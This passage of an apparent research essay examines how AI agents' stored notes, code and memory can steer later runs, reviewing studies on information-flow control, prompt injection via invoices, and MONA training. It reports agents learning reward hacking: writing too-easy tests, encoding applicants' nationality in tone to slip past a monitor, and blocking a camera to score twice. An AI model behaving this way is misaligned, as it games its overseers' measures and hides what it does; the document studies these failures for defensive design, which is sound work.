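An incentive can survive the cut if the part that stays in the score carries information about the part that doesn't. Armstrong and Gorman show this with a mobile game in which an AI system chooses opponents for new players and tries to increase purchases. The system can match a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, concludes that the weapon decided the fight, and buys it. To discourage this, the designers cut the player's *item ranking*, or opinion of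 how good each weapon is. The system must then predict purchases as if the player still had their original ranking.

In one version of the game, the system chooses between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the beginner the same lesson about how to play, that swords are useful. With the original ranking restored, the predicted player sees no difference between the swords and buys the cheaper one. The cut works here because the system gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

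Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is also no better than the longsword. Players use a mace differently from a sword, so the opponent's weapon now affects the beginner's *gameplay knowledge*, which the designers did not cut. The system's records contain only the first two rows below, but the cut score depends on the third.

| Opponent's weapon | Gameplay knowledge | Item ranking | Purchase |
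| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longsword | How to use a sword | Weapons equal | Longsword |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Mace better | Mace |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Weapons equal | Never observed |

Two rules fit the records equally well. Players may buy the weapon they rank highest or the one they have learned to use. Under the ranking rule, the system predicts a longsword in the third row, and the cut works. If the system follows the knowledge rule instead, it predicts a mace and keeps matching beginners with mace players despite the cut.

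More records of the same kind would not help. The cut score uses the probability

P(purchase | opponent, ranking = original),

and when the opponent has a mace, the ranking never keeps its original value. The records therefore say nothing about this probability. Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If the system chooses each opponent half the time, gameplay knowledge and item ranking share one bit of information in the mace game and none in the sword game.

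They also expect the errors to be skewed in a harmful direction. Before the cut, manipulative matches led to high spending, and those matches leave typical traces in gameplay knowledge. A system that learns from the records will tend to associate these traces with high spending. Restoring the old ranking may weaken that association without removing it.

A repository's code and notes probably share information too, since one commit often changes both for the same reason. A designer who estimates the cut score from logs may therefore attribute an effect of the notes to the code. Unlike the game's designers, a repository's designer can build the combination of code and notes missing from the logs and run it. This test shows which part had the effect, but it doesn't help if some of the steering comes from the code itself.

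### Side effects, and the cost of cutting more

Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent may influence a variable it has no incentive to control, especially if the variable is statistically related to the reward. They had first called their concept a "control incentive" and added "instrumental" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because an agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

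The two positions are compatible because the agent's learned model can differ from the designer's diagram. The theorem about incentives applies if the model separates knowledge from ranking correctly, and any remaining influence is then a side effect. If the model instead uses knowledge as a substitute for ranking, the agent maximises a different objective from the one in the diagram, and the theorem offers no protection.

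Holtman redrew the game with an additional arrow straight from the choice of opponent to purchases. For example, a beginner whose opponent steals all their possessions has to buy replacements. In his version, the designers can cut gameplay knowledge as well as item ranking, which deals with the mace. They can then look for further variables along the remaining arrow and cut those too, but each cut further weakens the system's ability to take sensible actions that increase purchases. He suggests that anyone willing to go that far could more easily choose opponents at random.

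In the same way, the designer of a coding agent could cut notes, then comments, then names, then tests, as each turns out to carry some influence. This would eventually lead to the repository cut, under which the agent in the four-option example did nothing.

### Mixed states that never occur

Some combinations are rare rather than absent, which causes a different problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a few players who face the mace and keep their original ranking, perhaps artists who like the look of the mace but never notice how powerful a weapon is. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on these artists' buying habits.

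In a repository's logs, new code appears beside old notes mainly when somebody forgot to update the notes, and such commits may be careless in other ways. For illustration, suppose later runs pass 80 per cent of the time after a careful refactor and 50 per cent after a rushed one, whatever the notes contain. If 15 of the 20 logged refactors with old notes were rushed, the average pass rate for all 20 is 57.5 per cent. A designer who used this average to score a careful refactor would undervalue it by 22.5 percentage points.

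Running the mixed state replaces the estimate with a measurement, but old notes can still distort the result if they clash with the new code, for example after a refactor renames a function. Some mixed states can't run at all. If the new code needs a setting that the old configuration lacks, the program won't start, and a sound refactor will score as if it had no value to later runs.

Armstrong and Gorman suggest basing the hypothetical case on a random future event, which carries no information about what the agent does now. A designer could draw lots after each run to decide whether the next run gets the new notes or the old ones, and score the agent only on the draws that deliver the old ones. The combination would then occur regularly, and later runs would adapt to it. But real work would often be done with outdated notes, and a program that could not start under the old configuration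 still could not start.

### Content that helps by steering

Some stored content is useful only because it changes what later runs do:

- A test for correct rounding does nothing for a program that already rounds correctly. Its value comes from the later run that breaks the rounding, sees the test fail and repairs the mistake. If the test expects the wrong answer, it will lead later runs to put the error into the program.
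- An *interface* is the set of functions through which other code uses a module. If the only function for saving a record also checks it, later runs will check their records because there is no easier way to save them. An interface that makes it easier to skip the check might speed up later runs and raise their scores while letting bad data through.
- A naming scheme that marks a function as outdated discourages later runs from using it. This is helpful if the function is faulty, but not if the agent merely wants later runs to use its own replacement.

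Maintainability is also a cross-run effect by definition, because code is maintainable if later changes to it are easy and seldom break anything. Two repositories that behave identically today can differ in maintainability if one will be harder to change or more likely to break when changed. A designer who removes the reward for all cross-run effects therefore also removes the reward for maintainable code.

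A finer split doesn't help with such content. The agent writes one interface, which affects both sound work and gaming, so the designer can't cut the second effect and keep the first. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar limit with content that is both interesting and radicalising, and suggest that future work study such cases as incentivised side effects. For now, the designer has to judge whether a particular influence is good or bad, which the cut was supposed to make unnecessary.

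### How much leakage is enough

A leak does not always change what the agent does. In the four-option example, cutting the notes removed the whole steering gain of 8 from the score. Suppose instead that a fraction *f* of this gain passes through the code, which the score still counts. The patch with steering then scores 2.5 + 8*f*, and the sound refactor scores 7. Steering wins once

2.5 + 8*f* > 7,

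which means that *f* is above about 56 per cent. If half of the gain leaks, steering scores 6.5, the agent still chooses the refactor, and the task loss is zero. If 60 per cent leaks, steering scores 7.3, and the task loss is 4.5.

The threshold is this high only because the example makes the agent choose between refactoring and steering. If it can do both, steering carries the same 0.5 deduction with the refactor as it did with the patch. The combination then scores 6.5 + 8*f*, which is more than 7 when *f* is above 6.25 per cent.

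| Share of steering gain that leaks | Patch with steering | Sound refactor | Refactor with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 60% | 7.3 | 7 | 11.3 |

An agent that can add steering to good work will do so whenever the leaked gain exceeds the extra effort. The task loss is then only 0.5, plus any harm the steering does, so a designer who checks only the refactor's quality may not notice a problem.

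The four-way test of code and notes also gives an estimate of *f*, the gaming rate with only the code new divided by the rate with both parts new. An estimate made before training may be too low, because once the score counts only what passes through the code, training favours any steering that the code can carry. The designer therefore has to measure *f* again after training.

### Noninterference

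Research on computer security offers a definition of separation that does not depend on anybody's incentives. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To state this exactly, let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let p(*w*) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. Write *w*ᵤ for what user *u* sees after *w*. Noninterference requires

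*w*ᵤ = p(*w*)ᵤ

for every possible sequence *w* and every user *u* in the second group.

For stored state, the first group is the earlier run and *u* is the later one. Goguen and Meseguer's first example is a shared file. If the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting the file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use them to change what that user reads from it. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that it doesn't exist. For the later run, this has the same effect as a reset, so strict noninterference blocks all the useful work along with the unwanted influence.

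Experiments cannot establish noninterference, because it must hold for every possible sequence of commands. Averages can also hide effects that cancel out, which is why Chen and Lin distinguish isolation for each individual from isolation on average. A designer who wants noninterference has to prove it from how the system works.

Strict noninterference is too restrictive for most agents. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool whose effects an outsider might see. They instead use a weaker property that prevents an agent from copying secret data to outsiders but not from revealing something about the data through its choice of actions.

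Another way to relax the rule is to permit particular channels. Goguen and Meseguer allow policies under which one group can affect another only through a named set of commands. Later researchers developed *declassification*, the deliberate release of specified secret information. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) explains that noninterference rules out a program that reveals even one bit of a secret, while a declassification policy accepts the program if it reveals only what the policy releases. The corresponding exception for untrusted data is *endorsement*, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. Endorsement is closer to the problem of stored state, where the designer is more concerned with what a later run acts on than with what is disclosed to it.

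Neither exception covers everything a reader can infer. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave aside how unauthorised information can be inferred from authorised information. Armstrong and Gorman's system makes a similar inference when it uses gameplay knowledge in place of item ranking.

### A small set of outputs and a confined reader

Endorsement is safest when the permitted channel can carry very little information. Costa and colleagues built an agent, FIDES, that labels data by type as well as source. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a limited number of bits, and free text has no fixed limit. When the agent needs information from an untrusted document, a separate language model without tools reads the document and answers in the required format. A policy can then let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer but not on free text from the same document.

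Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give the example of an agent that sorts an untrusted email into one of *n* categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The sender can influence which category the agent picks but cannot put their own words into the subject line, so the subject line conveys at most log₂ *n* bits of their influence, or 3 bits for eight categories.

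A limit on each message does not limit the total information passed. Fifty runs that each choose one of eight categories can together pass on up to 150 bits. Garby and colleagues describe how a system that tries again after each refusal can leak a whole secret one bit at a time if nothing tracks the information that passes from one attempt to the next.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of the possible harm, since a single bit can decide whether a later run skips its tests. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, the payment goes to the attacker even though the agent does what the user asked. The designer therefore has to permit only values that are acceptable whatever the agent's reason for choosing them.

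A split can be information-clean if the earlier run can pass on only one of a small, fixed set of approved values and the later run cannot see anything else the earlier run changed. A whole-dollar refund of up to 500 dollars comes close to meeting these conditions. It has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits, and a payment program can read the amount without seeing the conversation behind it. The designer would also have to check the amount against what the customer agreed to, since a 500-dollar refund is acceptable only if somebody promised it. Rewarding the earlier run for recording the right amount, and not for the later run's success, would make the split incentive-clean as well.

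Girrens and Wang's system similarly limits what the reader sees. It saves the results of each request, but the model that plans the next request sees only trusted descriptions of them, such as the fact that an invoice exists. The system fetches the contents while carrying out the finished plan, and they cannot change it. This protects the planner from the text of an invoice, but an earlier run could still influence a later one if it could write the descriptions in its own words.

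In tests on linked requests, the agent completed 62.5 per cent of tasks when the planner saw only descriptions. Adding a rule that stopped untrusted data from driving trusted actions reduced this to 35.3 per cent, and one type of attack then succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time. With the rule, later requests still retrieved the stored result they needed in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent without it. Most of the lost work therefore came from limits on using the results rather than from failures to find them. Many ordinary tasks, such as paying an invoice, require an agent to act on outside information.

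Endorsement, which lets an agent mark the untrusted values it will accept, may recover some of this work. Garby and colleagues tested it in a banking agent that writes its plan, including any endorsements, before it reads outside data. With one model, the agent completed 36 of 48 attempts with endorsement and 30 without it. With another, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. The margins of error were around 20 percentage points, so the gain is uncertain. Across three models, the version with endorsement resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

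The reader also has to stay confined after it receives a value. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that permits a release only once, for one sender, one destination and one exact content, but does not control what the recipient does next. If a later run copies an approved value into its own notes, subsequent runs may read the value there for some other purpose.

### Why free-form code and prose do not qualify

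Free-form text fails the condition on outputs because nobody can list the permitted values in advance. A one-kilobyte file can store up to 8,192 bits, so a designer could not approve every possible version. A shorter list of approved texts would exclude most good work, since the designer seldom knows beforehand what the right refactor looks like.

It also fails the condition on readers. A language model takes in its whole context as a single stream of text, in which instructions, facts and code from different sources affect the same output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes tracking labels through a language model as an open challenge. Costa and colleagues give each answer the combined restrictions of everything the model read, so one untrusted note makes the whole answer untrusted. They also mention a more permissive method, which finds the messages that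 influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, but this helps only if the untrusted note was not one of them.

How much this matters depends on whether the later run has to read the stored text or can use it without reading it. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of actions solves it whatever the data are. An agent can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, but it has to read a to-do list to complete the items on it.

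Whether a date parser allows a clean split depends on how a later run uses it. If the run only calls the parser, it can pass in text and receive a valid date or an error without seeing the code. The designer can limit the dates to a fixed range and check them independently. If the run has to repair or extend the parser, it must read the source, including the names and comments the earlier run chose. The sound refactor also depends on later runs reading the source, because its later gain of 6 comes from making the code easier for other runs to read and change.

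## What experiments show about withholding stored state

The later gain of 6 from the sound refactor was an invented number. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how much real stored state helps later runs. Most of them physically withhold, replace or restrict the state, so they don't measure the task loss that a path-specific objective would cause. Farquhar and colleagues' recommendation experiment did change the score, but its useful work reached the reward by a separate path from the unwanted influence. Nobody seems to have directly measured task loss when the useful work is in stored state.

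The value of stored state can be larger or smaller than the loss from a cut. Suppose later runs succeed 50 per cent of the time without notes and 60 per cent with the notes that agents write today. Withholding the notes lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. A cut causes no loss if today's notes are as good as notes can be and an agent trained under the cut keeps writing them out of habit. But if an agent given credit for later results would learn to write notes that raise the rate to 75 per cent, while an agent trained under the cut would stop writing any, the loss from the cut is 25 points, less whatever effort it saves.

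### Memory kept between tasks

Memory helps most when a later run has no other source for a fact, as in the customer-support tasks of Mishra and Mishra, where agents without memory never succeeded. When a run can solve the task without memory, memory helps less and sometimes does harm. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) gives success rates on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Without memory, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters solved 72.4 per cent of the tasks, and one with 72 billion solved 87.3 per cent. With complete records of earlier runs, they solved 20.1 and 69.4 per cent. MATE, a method that adapts stored records to the task at hand, raised the rates to 81.3 and 93.3 per cent. MATE's gain over no memory was statistically significant only for the larger model.

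The smaller model would therefore gain about 52 points or lose about 9 if memory were withheld, depending on the form of the memory. A cut on the earlier run might leave MATE's improvement intact, since nobody can adapt a record to a task before knowing the task. If the later run does the adapting, its own score can reward it, and the cut would then affect only what the earlier run recorded. Extra attempts may also make up for missing memory. Reflexion, an older method that gave the agent up to three attempts at the same task, did about as well as MATE did with one.

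Other measurements show smaller effects. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tests memory in teams of agents that work through long sequences of tasks. Its new memory design raised one Qwen model's average score on database tasks by 3.19 points compared with no memory. With other memory designs, performance was more likely to decline over the sequence. In *From Language to Action* (2026), agents controlling a robot could consult up to three earlier attempts. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded slightly more often as these memories accumulated, but Qwen3 Coder improved on one task and got worse on another. The overall effect was inconclusive. The clearest gains come from researchers testing their own designs, and may not carry over to ordinary memory stores.

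The measured value of a memory also depends on how reliably the agent reading it acts on it. In a pilot for their benchmark, Mishra and Mishra found that agents with the correct fact in their context failed to act on it about half the time (45 to 53 per cent, depending on the implementation). If later runs acted on stored facts more reliably, the same memory would be worth more, and removing the incentive to write it would increase the task loss.

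### Repository instruction files

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md let researchers measure the value of notes separately from that of code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. They used 300 tasks from popular Python repositories that had no instruction file and 138 tasks from less popular repositories whose developers had written one. In both sets, each agent was also tested with a file it had generated from the repository.

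The generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 per cent on the popular repositories and 2 per cent on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 per cent. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also increased the cost of a task by 20 per cent on the popular repositories and 23 per cent on the others.

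The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository. But overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant code sooner.

Stored instructions can therefore change a later run's behaviour considerably without making it more successful. On these tasks, a split that keeps code and cuts instruction files would remove the reward for a strong means of steering and lose little useful work. However, the tests checked only whether the code worked, so the success rate doesn't reflect the loss to a maintainer who wants later runs to follow unusual conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend instruction files for that purpose.

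A smaller experiment, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), had a similar result. Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with three attempts at each task under each of three conditions. Claude Code passed 53.3 per cent of its attempts with no file and 55.6 per cent with the developers' file in its prompt. Codex passed 58.8 per cent without the file and 56.9 per cent with it. Results were similar in the third condition, where the agents could look up pages from a repository wiki. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since by Khatri's own estimate it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57 per cent of the time. But Khatri also examined attempts that had nearly passed, and found that they failed because of implementation mistakes that facts about the repository would not have prevented.

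One file did seem to save time by warning that the repository's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This comparison covers only five tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, a measure of task loss has to include effort, because a note can save time even if the later run would have succeeded without it.

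### Code that agents inherit from earlier runs

Because a later task usually has to start from some code, researchers compare agents working on their own earlier code with agents working on the developers' code, rather than withholding a repository's code entirely. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents either attempted each goal separately, starting from the developers' code, or worked through a project's goals in order, keeping their own changes. The score for each goal combined the share of required features that worked and a measure of how rarely the agent broke existing features.

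Agents scored above 80 per cent on separate goals, but the best of 12 models reached only 38 per cent when it had to keep its own changes. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2 to 21.1 per cent. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, while the features they had broken accumulated. The code may not account for the whole difference, because agents in the continuous version also had to keep track of a long stream of work.

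In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and extend them as the specification changed, over 196 steps in 36 problems. The best of 15 models passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the steps, or 28.1 per cent if tests carried over from earlier steps are excluded. The code's structure also deteriorated in 77 per cent of the sequences, with a growing share of the program's complexity in functions that were already complicated.

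Instructions to write cleaner code reduced the initial amount of redundant code by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without them. They also raised the cost of each step by an average of 12.1 per cent and lowered correctness by 2.3 points. If better structure takes effort now and helps only later, a later-run cut gives an agent no reason to provide it. The runs with these instructions started their later steps from cleaner code, but they also had a different prompt, so Orlanski and colleagues' results don't show the effect of cleaner code by itself. The later steps might also have been harder than the early ones regardless of the starting code.

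*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the difficulty of a task from the state of the code. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Agents attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The instructions, model and hidden tests were the same for both attempts, and only the repository carried over from one task to the next. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

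Agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code than on the developers' code. On the first change in each sequence, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, which gives a rough idea of the variation due to chance. When success also required passing the tests from earlier tasks, agents succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time on the developers' code and 19.6 per cent on their own.

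Most of this loss came from faults that were already detectable when the earlier run ended. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the agent's own code failed tests from earlier tasks before the new task began. In these pairs, agents' success rate on new tasks was 7.6 points lower on their own code than on the developers' code. In the remaining pairs the gap was 1.4 points, small enough to be chance. Weighted by size, the pairs with inherited failures account for about nine-tenths of the overall loss on new tasks. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task, agents did at least about as well on their own code as on the developers'. Their success rate on old and new tests together was 2.7 points higher on their own code, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

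A later-run cut still counts the tests at the end of a run, so if the designer includes tests from earlier tasks, the agent is still rewarded for avoiding most of the damage. A repository cut removes that reward too. On this evidence, a later-run cut might cause a coding agent fairly little task loss over the next one or two tasks. But the agents tested had not been trained under a cut, and may have written better code than an agent that had learned to save effort wherever the tests allow it. The changes were also small, with the developers' version of a typical change altering 17 lines, compared with an average of 570 in the development goals that Deng and colleagues used. That difference may partly explain why the loss in Deng and colleagues' experiments was so much larger.

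One of Pan and colleagues' cases resembles the contrast between the quick patch and the sound refactor. The first task was to make a scheduling program work under Python 3. The developers defined replacements for the outdated names once, for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. On the third task, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests because later code in the project used names that only the developers' version had defined for the whole module. A later-run cut would have given both versions the same credit for passing the first task's tests. The comparison favours the developers, since other people had written the later code to fit their version.

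Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of an agent's code that made the next task harder. None of the six they measured, including the size of the change and the complexity of the code, predicted when an agent would fail on its own code after succeeding on the developers' code. There were only 36 such failures, so the search could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result suggests that the structural decline in SlopCodeBench is weak evidence that later runs do worse, until somebody tests this over longer sequences.

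### Errors carried into later tasks

A later run can repeat an earlier fault in new code as well as inherit it. In another case from Pan and colleagues, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from a string. It split the text into lines and dropped the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. When the agent later had to make a related part of the program accept strings, it reused its faulty method and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' code instead, it used their method and passed. Only 1.9 per cent of the later runs that started with failing tests ended with every test passing, though the agents could not see those tests.

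Faults also accumulate over longer sequences. When Deng and colleagues traced chains of errors in Claude Opus 4.6's work, they found that inherited failures made up a growing share of its problems as a project went on. In memory stores, a record of a real success can do harm, just as a false record can. Ding and colleagues warn that after one success, an agent may repeat the procedure in a situation it no longer fits. This may have happened to the household agents that received complete records of earlier runs.

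As far as these experiments show, the harm was accidental. None of them tested whether agents learn to steer later runs for reward, so they don't measure how much unwanted influence a cut would remove. They do show another way that cutting adds to task loss, which includes any harm that a more careful run would have prevented. A designer who stops counting later results also stops rewarding an agent for avoiding mistakes that appear only in later runs.

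### Restricted data flows

Some systems keep stored state but limit what a later run may do with it. Under Girrens and Wang's rule against letting untrusted data drive trusted actions, the agent kept a little over half of its successes on linked requests.

These restrictions apply to the later run's actions whether or not the earlier run had any incentive to influence them. A path-specific objective doesn't impose this limit, so an agent trained under one could still pay an invoice from a stored file. The lost successes therefore reflect the task loss from an information-clean split more closely than the loss from an incentive-clean one.

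The following table brings the measurements together. Differences between rows reflect the tasks and models as well as the kind of state.

| Study | State withheld, replaced or restricted | Task result | What the study cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mishra and Mishra | Facts from earlier runs | 0% without memory, 55–100% with it | How often real tasks depend on earlier runs |
| *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* | Records of earlier household tasks | Smaller model: 72.4% without, 20.1% with full records, 81.3% with adapted ones | What a run would record without credit for later results |
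| *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* | A team's memory | One model scored 3.19 points higher with memory on database tasks | Whether other memory designs would bring the same gain |
| *From Language to Action* | Up to three earlier robot runs | Small changes in both directions | The effect of a larger store |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Instruction files | No significant change from having no file | The value of conventions that tests don't check |
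| Khatri | Instruction files | Claude Code: 53.3% without, 55.6% with; Codex: 58.8% and 56.9% | Any but a very large effect |
| Deng and colleagues | The agent's earlier code, replaced by the developers' | Over 80% on the developers' code, at most 38% on its own | How much of the gap comes from the code alone |
| Orlanski and colleagues | None; agents extend their own code | At most 14.8% of steps fully correct | What cleaner code contributes apart from the prompt |
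| Pan and colleagues | The agent's earlier code, replaced by the developers' | 5.6 points fewer new tasks solved on its own code | Effects beyond two later tasks |
| Girrens and Wang | Use of untrusted data in trusted actions | 62.5% before the rule, 35.3% after | The loss from removing only the incentive |

### A direct test of task loss

A direct test would leave the stored state in place and change only the reward. The experimenter would train several copies of one model on the same sequences of tasks, with the same tools and the same charge for effort. Each copy would get a different score:

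- the result of the current run plus all later success, including success by gaming;
- the result of the current run plus later success by sound work only;
- the result of the current run alone, which is the later-run cut;
- the result of the current run plus the later run's result with the new code and the old notes, which is the split.

The experimenter needs two sets of tests to tell sound work from gaming. The experimenter scores later runs on a visible set with deliberate weaknesses, then uses a thorough hidden set to check whether the software works. A run that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has probably gamed the visible ones. The hidden tests let the experimenter reward intended value directly, much as the corrected reward did in the ice-cream game. An ordinary designer may have no such tests, so this setup is an experiment rather than a remedy.

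After training, each copy would work on repositories it had not seen before. A separate reader model, which the experimenter doesn't train, would then attempt the same follow-up tasks on the repositories that the copies left behind. Using the same reader throughout prevents a difference in the copies' skill from being mistaken for a difference in what they stored. The comparison would otherwise follow the paired design of Pan and colleagues. Running the reader on two identical repositories would show how much its results vary by chance.

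Suppose a passed task is worth 1 point and the experiment gives these totals for 100 sequences, each with one later task.

| Training score | Current tasks passed | Later tasks passed by sound work | Later tasks passed by gaming | Effort | Intended value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All later success | 70 | 45 | 25 | 8 | 107 |
| Later sound work only | 70 | 60 | 0 | 8 | 122 |
| Later-run cut | 70 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 115 |

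The cut loses 122 − 115 = 7 points of task value, but it is still 8 points better than rewarding all later success. If the reader passed 40 later tasks on repositories without the first run's work, withholding the best agent's work would reduce the number of later tasks passed by 20, twice the reduction from the cut. The 7-point estimate may be too low, because training on intended value doesn't guarantee that an agent finds the best available action.

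The result could depend on which later tasks are chosen. If they only repeat what the first run's tests already covered, withholding stored state will appear harmless. *SWE-CI* (2026) uses a better criterion, measuring maintainability by whether the software works after future modifications. The sequences should include cases like the scheduling program, where the better change brings no benefit until somebody builds on it.

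A capable model can write plausible advice before it has done any work, so notes need a separate comparison. *EvoClawBench* (2026) compares agents given no skill document, a skill document written before the task, or one written after it, each in a fresh workspace. Adding these conditions to an experiment that withholds notes would show how much of a note's value comes from what the agent learned during the run.

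The experiment would also have to be large. With 1,996 pairs, Pan and colleagues could estimate the loss on new tasks to within about 1.5 points. With 200 similar pairs, the margin would be about 5 points, nearly as large as the effect they found. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take about 120 to 200 tasks, and that adding tasks helps more than repeating the same ones. The experiment would also need several training runs for each score, because two runs with the same score can produce different habits.

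Finally, the experimenter should measure the loss at several points during training. When the cut is first made, the agent will still write notes and tidy code out of habit, and it may stop only after it learns that they bring no return. The untrained curator in SkillOS corresponds only to the start of that training.

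## Ways to restore the reward for work that the cut removed

If an agent does too little useful work under a later-run cut, a designer can keep the cut and reward that work in another way. An overseer can estimate the work's later value when the run ends, or a separate model can try out the new code on a copy of the repository. Alternatively, the designer can drop the cut, count the actual later results toward the reward, and penalize the agent for influencing later runs. Each of these methods can also restore some reward for steering.

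### An overseer's estimate

With an overseer, the score is the test result, minus costs, plus the overseer's estimate of what the work will be worth later. In the four-option example, the quick patch scored 3 under the later-run cut, the sound refactor 1 and the patch with a steering note 2.5. Suppose the overseer credits the refactor with *x*, the steering note with *y* and the other options with nothing. The refactor then scores 1 + *x* and the steering patch 2.5 + *y*. The agent chooses the refactor only if it beats both the quick patch (*x* > 2) and the steering patch (*x* > *y* + 1.5).

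A rough estimate from the overseer is enough to restore the right choice. The refactor's real later gain is 6, and the overseer needs to recognise just over a third of it while giving the note no credit. What the overseer estimates matters more than how accurately it does so. A perfect forecast of later *scores* would make *x* 6 and *y* 8, and the agent would write the steering note for a total of 10.5. General caution, such as crediting every option with half its later score, also fails, because the refactor then gets 4 and the steering patch 6.5. The overseer has to recognise the note as steering, or at least not see how it would raise later scores.

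The condition is stricter if the agent can add the note to the refactor. The note takes 0.5 in effort, so the agent adds it whenever *y* exceeds 0.5, however large *x* is.

### How MONA trains an agent

*MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, tests this kind of approval in a training method of the same name, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose the action *a* that maximises

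*r*(*a*) + E[all later rewards],

where *r*(*a*) is the reward for the present step. MONA trains it to maximise

*r*(*a*) + *A*(*a*),

where *A*(*a*) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can rely on human judgement, a written rule or another model, but must not look at what the action actually led to. The agent therefore learns to prepare for the future only in ways that the overseer expects to help. In the paper, a step is usually one turn within an episode, but the same rule applies to stored state if each run counts as a step.

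Approval has to be combined with the short-sighted training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that an agent planning over many steps can use early steps to influence the approval it gets later.

### Three test environments

The first of MONA's test environments resembles the loosened-test problem. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct tests that were too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests.

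The MONA agent got the same rewards for each step, but the reward for passing the tests did not count towards the step in which it wrote them. Across ten training runs of each method, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the hidden tests. It also tried easy tests during training, but they gave it no advantage.

In the second environment, the agent rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It named neither nationality, so a monitor that penalised such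 mentions found almost nothing to penalise. When the experimenters changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance stayed the same, at about the best level possible without knowing the nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

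Approval in Camera Dropbox came from the calculated value of a well-behaved policy, so the experimenters could add errors to the approval. With larger errors, the short-sighted agent completed the task less reliably. Counting more of the agent's real future rewards improved its performance but eventually led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, the agent at an intermediate setting did well without blocking the camera. The equivalent for stored state would be to count the real results of the next few runs and use approval for everything after them. That would restore the incentive for any steering that raised the agent's reward within those runs.

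### The cost and limits of approval

An agent trained with MONA gets no credit for a good action if the overseer can't see why it is good. The MONA paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. The paper, published in January 2025, advised against training the agents of that time with MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most exploits.

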